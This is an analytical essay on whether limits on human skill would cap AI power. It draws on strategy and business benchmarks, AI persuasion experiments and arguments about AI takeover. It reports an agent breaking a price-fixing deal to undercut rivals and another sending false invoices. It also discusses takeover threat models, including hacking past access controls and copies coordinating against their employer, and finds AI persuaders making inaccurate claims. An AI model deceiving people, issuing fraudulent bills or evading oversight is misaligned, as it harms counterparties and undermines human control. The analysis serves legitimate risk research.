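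We don't know how much of the conquests' success was due to strategy, because we can't rerun them without smallpox or with a mediocre commander. They do show that a modest advantage can be enough against opponents who are divided and have never met anything like the attacker. But opponents learn how the attacker fights. In 1536, Inca forces destroyed several Spanish columns by trapping them in mountain gorges, where horses were little use, and rolling rocks onto them.

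### Diplomacy and wargames

Researchers can repeat games as often as they like, including Diplomacy, in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's program Cicero combined a language model, which wrote the messages, with a planning program that predicted the other players' moves. In 2022 it played 40 online games against people who didn't know it was a machine. It scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. That put it among strong human players, but not as far ahead of them as engines are in chess.

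Later studies tested general-purpose models. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played 20 games as France against six copies of a weaker model. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players couldn't send messages, but by only 0.65 points when they could, a gap that chance could easily explain. Better calculation may help less once players can make deals, though 20 games are too few to be confident.

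*DipLLM* (2025) compares a specially trained language model with Cicero, but only in Diplomacy games without messages, which leaves out negotiation, a large part of the game. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found strong correlations between people's negotiating tactics and their success.

Wargame studies mostly test whether models behave like people, not whether they would win. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier set of wargames in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. It argues that such studies usually leave out reputation and learning because they involve a single decision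 or very simple payoffs. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that models often made choices similar to people's in geopolitical simulations and left more competitive scenarios to future work.

*WGSR-Bench* (2025) counts victories, and its language-model agent won half its games or fewer against demonstration opponents in 11 of 13 scenarios. The models tested are now old, and beating a demonstration program would be weak evidence that a model could beat a general.

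### Running a simulated company

Business simulations give clearer scores. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an AI agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising and funds research, but must use sales and complaints to infer what customers want. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a football club for 20 simulated years and never shows them players' true ability. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tests how well agents manage a company's finances. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run a vending machine for a simulated year. Epoch AI's description of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, includes Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn.

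| Test | Best AI result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench, final cash | $12.6 million | $15.8 million for a simple set of rules |
| FM-Bench, score | 90.9 | 74.6 for the best of six first-time human players |
| Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?, score | $78.8 million | $152.2 million for human experts |
| Vending-Bench 2, final cash | $15,515 | about $63,000 for a strong human strategy (estimate) |

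The humans beaten in FM-Bench were beginners, and the CFO test used models that developers have since replaced. No people took the CEO-Bench test. Its winning rules kept prices fixed and concentrated on a few customer groups. Their success is weak evidence for Barak and Edelman's view that simple rules do as well as sophisticated plans in an uncertain world, because Chen and colleagues picked the best version of the rules after trying many in the same simulator, while each model started without that knowledge. They also loosely estimate that the simulated company could have earned $2.2 billion, about 140 times what the rules earned. Even if that estimate is much too high, the company could have earned far more than it did.

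FM-Bench shows how much hidden information hurts performance. A script that could see players' true ability and the prices sellers would accept scored 95.5, less than five points above the best model, Claude Fable 5. But the score is logarithmic, so if the whole gap came from the value added to the club, the script would have added about 1.6 times as much. The script bought every player with its first offer, while the typical model made 30 offers for each player it signed. Models also didn't always act on the right policy when they knew it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notes that it should spend its idle cash on better players, but it finished with about 2.1 billion of the game's credits unspent.

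Staying ahead appears to be much harder when rivals adapt. In the four highest-scoring games against fixed opponents, the model won the league title and held it through the final year. When 15 models competed in one league, ten won the title at least once, and the champion kept it in only 2 of 19 seasons, because rivals bid for the same players. Claude Fable 5 still finished with the highest overall score. Wang and colleagues ran this league only once, so luck may have affected the order. In CEO-Bench, removing the competitor made the task significantly easier.

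Opponents also remember being cheated and can retaliate. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of another Andon Labs simulation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals all bought drinks for $1.50. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then sold its own for $2.14. Suppose three sellers split 300 sales a day equally when their prices match, but the cheapest takes them all when one undercuts the others. Keeping the agreement earns each seller $65 a day, and breaking it earns the cheat $192. If the rivals respond by cutting prices until everyone earns $10 a day, the cheat is worse off by the fourth day. So cheating pays only if the game ends soon or the rivals are slow to react.

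*Business Arena* (2026) argues that all these tests face a difficulty because real markets have no single right answer to score against, and simplifying them removes much of what makes business hard. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had six agents trade with one another in a simulated coffee supply chain. The results show which model earns more, but not how any of the models would do against experienced human traders.

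Results in the real economy have been much worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, and one sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Neither test had a human comparison, and few people could build a profitable business in three days, so the results are better evidence about starting a business quickly than about strategy over years.

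### Strategy without long forecasts

Barak and Edelman's argument applies to plans that depend on a long chain of correct predictions. Good strategists often avoid such plans. They keep their options open, react quickly and take advantage of opponents' mistakes, just as someone can steer a chaotic system by correcting it frequently.

Suppose a company can build a factory for $10 million. The factory will be worth $18 million if demand is high and $4 million if it is low, and each is equally likely. Building now earns an average of $1 million. A trial that costs $1 million and reveals the demand lets the company build only when demand is high, which earns an average of

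*0.5 × (18 − 10) − 1 = 3*

million dollars. The company triples its expected profit without predicting demand any better in advance. The skill lies in thinking of the trial.

The better agents in CEO-Bench seemed to plan more flexibly. Their notes contained more "if-then" plans for different situations, and Claude Fable 5 kept changing its strategy until late in the simulation. This is only suggestive evidence that flexible planning caused the better results, because Chen and colleagues measured planning partly by counting the word "if", and stronger models differ in many other ways.

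Barak and Edelman could accept all of this and reply that a human chief executive with an AI adviser can also run trials and keep options open. The dispute is then about whether the human helps or gets in the way. In chess, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines alone during the 1990s and 2000s. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since engines improved sharply with AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything. People may stay useful for longer in business, where goals are less clear and much of the information isn't written down. In FM-Bench, the human players were good at some things the models did badly, such as abandoning a failing policy. Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether a human and an AI together would beat either alone, but haven't yet done so.

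## Are people near the limit of persuading one another?

Leaders and negotiators get much of their power by changing other people's minds, so a limit on persuasion would also limit their power. There are good reasons to expect such a limit. Most people's opinions fit their friends, their past and their interests, and anyone who hears a new argument may soon hear the other side's reply. Many people pay so little attention to politics that they hear neither. But human persuaders also have limits of their own. A canvasser remembers only so many facts and talks to one person at a time. An AI system can recall facts on almost any topic, adapt its arguments to each listener and hold millions of conversations at once.

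The ceiling on persuasion may also depend on what the persuader is trying to achieve. Most experiments have measured stated opinions, which people can change just by answering a survey differently. Changing behaviour is harder because it requires people to give up money, time or effort. Getting people to act against their own interest should be harder still, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better at this than trained humans.

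### What makes an AI system persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and AISI, led several of the largest experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what each change added:

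| Change | Added shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently afterwards | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

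Tailoring added the least, although many people fear it most. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Facts mattered more, and each additional checkable claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But many of the claims were false. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Telling another model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

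Instructions to use facts don't make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models this kind of instruction and found no overall benefit. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's persuasive effect roughly in half.

Making models larger adds 1.6 points to their persuasive effect for each tenfold increase in computing, so gaining 10 points through size alone would take about two million times as much. An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, found sharply diminishing returns to size for single messages. It tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people, and the leading models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. Conversation increases the effect at any size. In the 2025 study, talking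 with a model shifted opinions 41 to 52% more than reading a message it had written.

Even in 2025, the average AI model was much less persuasive than the best that could be made. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Among people who disagreed at first, the best combination would shift opinions by 26.5 points.

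### AI against debaters and canvassers

Earlier comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave mixed results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used stronger human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The top prize was £1,000. The people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

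| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. Once the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 debaters and members of the public did better than the AI did on average.

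The AI's lead came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied exactly with the coached debaters. This gives no sign that the AI has found better arguments than people can, though, as in forecasting, a tie doesn't show that either side has reached the limit of persuasion.

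Processing speed still counts as a source of skill, and here it raised the effect by about four points. But speed can't keep adding to the effect for long, because the listener has to read the messages and has limited attention. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims and wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which take about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading three times as many words would take about 24 minutes, longer than the typical 14-minute conversation.

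These were also typed conversations between strangers. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, though a real campaign would, and they might have done better face to face or with people who already trusted them.

Campaign advertisements are another benchmark. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as videos and advertisements. A year later, Chen, Kalla and Le reported that newer models did better. Conversations with them raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5. Better models are probably part of the reason, but the instructions had also changed, and the newer chatbots wrote about twice as much.

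### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI models tried to get participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

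The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Getting supporters to act is easier than converting opponents, so a large effect on behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

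The study of debaters and canvassers also tested donations. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much, though the most anyone could lose was £1.

Votes matter more, but the evidence about them is indirect. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The effect on views of a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs was more than 10 points, presumably because fewer people had firm opinions about it.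 Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But the chatbot experiment measured what people said about the candidates, not how they voted.

### Acting against one's own interest

None of these experiments tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because a person who signs a petition for a cause they support, or gives 20 pence to a children's charity, is not acting against their own interest in any ordinary sense.

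The closest test is a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), in which 888 people answered two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most had a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to be persuasive, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

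| Partner argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a paid human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People who followed bad advice lost money, so in one sense Claude was better than the human persuaders at getting people to act against their interest. But these people were trying to earn the reward and had been misled about how to do it. The experiment didn't test persuading people to do what they know will harm them. The human persuaders were also ordinary people, not the trained persuaders in the prediction, and only Claude's influence faded over the quiz.

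Fraudsters sometimes talk people out of their life savings, so people can clearly be persuaded to act against their own interests. Nobody knows whether AI could do this much more often than a skilled fraudster, and researchers can't ethically test this at realistic stakes. They could instead tell participants the odds of a losing bet and compare how many an AI and a skilled human each persuade to stake their bonus on it.

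### How long the effects last

A shift in opinion does little for a campaign if it disappears before the election. In Hackenburg's 2025 study, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, and in Lin's about a third did. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the debater and canvasser experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. When people were given a new chance to donate, neither the AI nor the human persuaders showed a lasting effect.

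Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the effect doesn't depend on the claims being true.

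Repeated conversations might make up for the decay. If each one added 10 points and 40% of the total survived each month, monthly conversations would level off at about

*10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points*

Nobody knows whether effects add up like this. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Dynamic Persuasion* that measuring how the effects of repeated exposure to partisan media build up would take an unrealistic number of participants.

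### What a few points would do in a close election

Suppose 10 million people vote and candidate A is losing to candidate B by 100,000 votes. A's campaign has an AI system that gets 3% of the people it talks with to switch from B to A. (This is a generous reading of Lin's result, since a 3-point rise in support need not change 3% of votes.) Each switch takes a vote from B and gives one to A, so A's position improves by

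*2 × (Rₐ × Dₐ − R_b × D_b)*

votes, where *R* is the number of people each campaign reaches and *D* is the share who switch.

| Situation | Net switches to A | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 0 | Loses by 100,000 |
| A reaches 500,000 voters | 15,000 | Loses by 70,000 |
| A reaches 2 million | 60,000 | Wins by 20,000 |
| A reaches 2 million, but a third of the effect survives | 20,000 | Loses by 60,000 |
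| Both reach 2 million with equal tools | 0 | Loses by 100,000 |
| Both reach 2 million, but B's tool moves only 2% | 20,000 | Loses by 60,000 |

A persuasion tool with a small effect can decide an election if only one side has it and uses it shortly before the vote. If both sides have it, their efforts largely cancel out, however skilful they are, and only the difference between them counts.

Reach also varies more than skill. The AI shifted opinions about 1.6 times as much as elite debaters did, but one campaign can easily reach ten times as many people as another. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues the same about online content in general. Voters can also ignore a message, whereas participants in the experiments were paid to keep talking. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to follow little political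 news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

Cost estimates suggest the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. Persuading 60,000 voters would then cost $2.9 to $4.4 million instead of $6 million. The saving is useful, but they found ordinary methods much easier to expand. Newer models may have lowered the cost per voter. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns tried AI texting in the midterms, sometimes to persuade voters.

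The companies that make chatbots already have an audience. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) cites a survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 42% of those users searched for information with them. If a chatbot that reached half the voters in the example got 1% of them to switch to A, it would erase B's lead. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when rival campaigns have equal access to the best AI, influence could pass to its suppliers, who decide what their models will argue for.

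A supplier that did this openly would lose some influence, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is partisan. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a brief lesson helps people resist. Knowing that the persuader is an AI seems to protect them much less. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be human or said it was an AI.

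## Can strength in some domains make up for ceilings in others?

An AI system could be far better than people at finding software flaws and proving theorems, only somewhat better at persuading voters, and equally good at forecasting elections. Its power would depend on how these abilities combine. A ceiling on forecasting or persuasion would limit everything the system does if it can achieve only as much as its weakest ability allows, but would hardly matter if its strongest ability can replace the others.

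### Weakest domain or strongest domain?

Suppose someone could score an agent in each domain on a common scale, with the best humans at 1. In the weakest-domain model, the agent's power is its lowest score:

*power = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)*

In the strongest-domain model, it is the highest:

*power = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)*

An agent that scores 100 at hacking, 10 at engineering and 1 at persuasion has a power of 1 if its weakest domain determines its power, and 100 if its strongest domain does. Kording and Marinescu's formula for combining physical capacity with intelligence approaches the first case when its exponent is far below zero and the second when its exponent is far above zero.

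Each side in the AI risk dispute tends to assume one of these models. Barak and Edelman argue that AI won't take over the world because of limits on long-term strategy, but this follows only if other skills can't replace strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes close to the strongest-domain model in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He asks why an agent that could design proteins to order would still need the rest of the economy, when it could build its own machinery. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capabilities is compatible with both models because it requires only some set of powerful tasks.

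Real projects usually fit neither, because a goal can have several routes and each route several steps. An agent has to complete every step of a route, but it needs only one route. Suppose a dishonest company wants to learn how a rival's new battery works, and its chances are as follows:

| Route | Chance of each step | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvent the battery | Design 90%, finish testing in time 20% | 18% |
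| Get an engineer to talk | Find one 90%, persuade them 10% | 9% |
| Break into the rival's computers | Get in 80%, find the files 95% | 76% |

A low ceiling on persuasion matters little to this company because it has a better way to reach its goal. But if it wanted to sell a million batteries, any plan would require a factory, and its skill at hacking wouldn't make the factory any faster.

Stolen information can also replace a forecast. Suppose a trader wants to know whether two firms will announce a merger next week, and the best possible forecast from public information is 30%. The irreducible part of the Brier score is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An intruder who has read the lawyers' drafts might be able to say 95% or 5%, which cuts it to about 0.05 without any improvement in forecasting skill. This works only if someone has already made the decision and written it down, so stealing files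 can't reveal the result of next year's election.

Skill in other domains can't shorten a drug trial that has to wait two years for a side effect to appear. A persuasive company might talk a regulator into approving the drug early, and a dishonest one might forge the results. Either would help a company that only wanted to sell the drug, but no one would know yet whether it was safe. So whether one skill can replace another depends partly on what the agent wants.

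A ceiling limits the agent's opponents too. If two competing companies both forecast demand as well as anyone can, the one with better engineers may win. Low ceilings therefore limit what an agent can achieve more than they limit its ability to beat its rivals, provided it is ahead in something that matters to the contest.

### Does intelligence itself have a ceiling?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. In March 2026 he argued that intelligence in this sense must have a limit. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", in a passage Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where more work changes little once the ball is nearly round. He thinks clever people are not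 quite at the bound. Machines have advantages such as speed and perfect recall, but in his view people can get most of these from tools.

The number-guessing game has this kind of bound. No strategy can guarantee success in fewer than ten questions, so a player who needs twelve has little left to gain.

But an agent can make up for a limit on how efficiently it learns by getting more experience, and so still become highly skilled. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go in three days and became far stronger than any human. It played 4.9 million games against itself, about 90 times as many as the roughly 55,000 a professional would play at five games a day for 30 years. With that many games, it could become stronger than the professional even if it learned less from each one.

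Towell accepts that returns diminish near an optimum but rejects the comparison to a ball. A single measure of roundness can't show that an agent can be close to the best possible performance at some tasks and far from it at others.

The investor Clifford Sosin thinks the limit comes from a lack of facts. Sébastien writes in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality* that Sosin sees reasoning as a way to fill the gaps between known facts. That is often enough to solve problems in law, coding and mathematics, but in biology, materials and economies someone has to run the experiment, because reasoning produces no new facts. Sosin still expects AI to have an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution.

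Reasoning can make new facts much easier to find. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position on the first night he looked. He still needed a telescope, but the calculation saved him from searching a much larger part of the sky.

It is also hard to tell how much more a better reasoner could learn from the facts already available. MIRI gives an example with coin tosses. A simple method called Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads, after *M* heads and *N* tails, as

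*(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)*

If the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated, this estimate settles at one third and its Brier score settles at about 0.22. A person soon spots the pattern and predicts the tosses almost perfectly. Someone who knew only Laplace's rule might think all of the 0.22 was irreducible.

The economist Noah Smith suspects that people may be in this position with parts of the world. Researchers never managed to reduce human language to simple laws, yet AI models use it fluently. Smith calls patterns like this "cloud laws", meaning regularities too complex for a person to grasp that AI could still use, and speculates that economies or turbulent air might have them. Smith accepts that individual reasoning may be near its limit but expects large gains anyway, because computers can run many copies of an AI, record workers' unwritten know-how and search huge amounts of data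 for cloud laws. Nobody yet knows how many fields have such laws.

A separate dispute is about the cost of making AI more intelligent. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that research spending per unit of AI progress was rising. METR, however, guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Rising costs could delay a far more capable system, but they wouldn't reduce what it could do once it existed.

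### How narrow is the human range?

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that exceptional intelligence doesn't bring proportionally exceptional power. If it did, he wrote, people with extremely high IQs would take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all humans occupy "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds.

His reason is genetic. Suppose a complex mental ability needs ten separate parts, and half the population has each part. The share of people who have all ten is

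*(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 1/1,000*

Yudkowsky argues that complex machinery in the brain must be common to nearly everyone, because natural selection would not strongly favour its parts if they rarely occurred together. Einstein therefore had much the same machinery as other people. Yudkowsky also proposes a test for any argument that intelligence beyond the human level would add little. The argument fails if it applies equally well to chimpanzees, since they also depend on their surroundings and on one another, yet humans became far more powerful than they did.

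The genetic argument is a good reason not to infer a limit from the careers of the most gifted people, but it doesn't show how much a better mind could do. The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker evidence than it looks, because people's greater power comes partly from language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

*The Problem* gives another reason to doubt that AI will stay near the human level for long. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while a larger human brain would need a wider birth canal. The essay predicts that strong AI systems will fall well outside the human range. That could be true of most abilities but not of forecasting, if people are already near the ceiling there.

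In her 2022 counterarguments for AI Impacts, Katja Grace treats headroom as varying from task to task and questions whether AI agents would be much better than people working with machines that have no goals of their own. These points reinforce each other. If a system under human control does a task 95% as well as an independent agent, people lose little by using the system they trust. If it does the task only 5% as well, they face much stronger pressure to hand the work to the agent.

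### Repeating a small advantage

An agent that has reached a ceiling can still gain by acting more often. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between two equally likely options and is right 54% of the time, which is the best anyone can do. If its mistakes are independent, it has about a 79% chance of being right in most of 101 decisions, and a more than 99% chance of being right in most of 1,001. Working faster lets it make those decisions sooner, since 1,001 decisions take about six weeks at an hour each but about 17 hours at a minute each.

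Mistakes are often not independent. A trader who wrongly believes that inflation will fall may lose on a hundred bets at once. If any two decisions have a correlation of *ρ* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always right or wrong together), then *n* decisions are worth about

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. The table gives the approximate chance of being right in the majority:

| Correlation | 101 decisions | 1,001 decisions |
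|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 72% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% |

When decisions have a correlation of 0.1, even a million of them are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. The agent is still right 54% of the time, but it loses most of the benefit of repetition.

Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share mistakes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects that developers will eventually make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams, but says that today's AI teams are much less varied. Some steps also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many copies are available.

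Naam (2026) concludes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* that running more agents in parallel makes many jobs faster but helps much less in solving harder problems. Naam notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. Large groups of people have similar trouble. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of players who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. More agents or people are therefore a poor substitute for skill on a single hard problem, but they are much more useful for work that divides into separate jobs, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws.

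### Could human-level systems be enough?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* that AI systems could overpower humanity without being superintelligent because there could be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could run many copies of it. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* puts Karnofsky's estimate at several hundred million copies, or about 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

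A calculation with round numbers shows where a figure like that can come from. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same amount of computing can run

*10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million*

copies for a year, which has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds. If training took only 10²⁶ operations, the answer would be about 30,000. The initial population therefore depends heavily on how much computing the first human-level system takes to train, though it could grow if the copies gained access to other computers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could take over the world* describes a later stage at which the world's hardware could run tens or hundreds of billions of them.

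*Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* quotes Karnofsky's analogy between AI and a huge, growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if none of the attackers was a genius. Ceilings on skill don't refute this argument, because the attackers only need to be as skilled as people.

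The argument requires the copies to act together. Being identical might help, since each copy could predict what the others would do and trust them more easily. But identical copies also have the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that the story of hundreds of millions of AI researchers turning on their employer leaves out geopolitics and how messy events would probably be. Rival governments would have their own AI systems and would be watching one another's.

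### When opponents have the same tools

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the question should centre on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. They divide the usual worry into two steps, that growing capabilities give AI systems more power and that this power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but think people can prevent AI systems from gaining too much power by restricting their access to systems and data, auditing them and monitoring what they do.

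The distinction is useful because an AI that could run a bank brilliantly has no power over a bank that denies it access. But hacking weakens the distinction, because it is the skill of gaining access without permission. If a system is good at finding software flaws, restrictions on it are only as strong as the software that enforces them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI. Where a task needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. If every improvement in AI also makes the people who use it more capable, no AI can become more capable than they are.

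That holds only if people have tools as good as their opponent's, the tools do what their users want, and people use them in time. In software security, attackers still have the advantage when both sides have equal tools, as long as developers repair only one in eight of the flaws they know about. People must also be able to direct their tools. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, contrasts superhuman chess, where people can mostly follow the program's moves, with systems that might become impossible to understand, and thinks whether people can follow a system may depend on the domain.

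Ceilings make it easier for rivals to catch up. A system that has reached the limit of forecasting can't improve any further, so a rival that arrives a year later can match it. In domains with plenty of room to improve, the leader may keep getting better and stay ahead.

### What each side would have to show

Critics who argue that ceilings would keep AI from gaining dangerous power would have to show that every workable route to it passes through a domain with a low ceiling, and that an agent couldn't get around that ceiling with money, stolen information or a very large number of attempts. Their best candidate for such a domain may be getting people to cooperate. An agent that seized control of a country would still need people to run its power stations and repair its computers, at least until robots could do the work, and it might not be able to persuade or force enough of them to help.

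People who expect strength in some domains to make up for ceilings in others would have to describe at least one complete route to power and show that an agent could finish every step against opponents with similar tools. Yudkowsky's example of designing proteins covers only the beginning of such a route. The agent would also need a laboratory to make the proteins, time to test them and some way to avoid being stopped. Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on superhuman skill, but it does depend on showing that enough copies of an AI could run, coordinate and avoid all making the same mistakes.

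Researchers could test parts of both cases. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. To test substitution, researchers could give a strong agent in a business simulation deliberately poor forecasts and measure how much profit it loses, then see how much it recovers when it is allowed to run trials or buy information.
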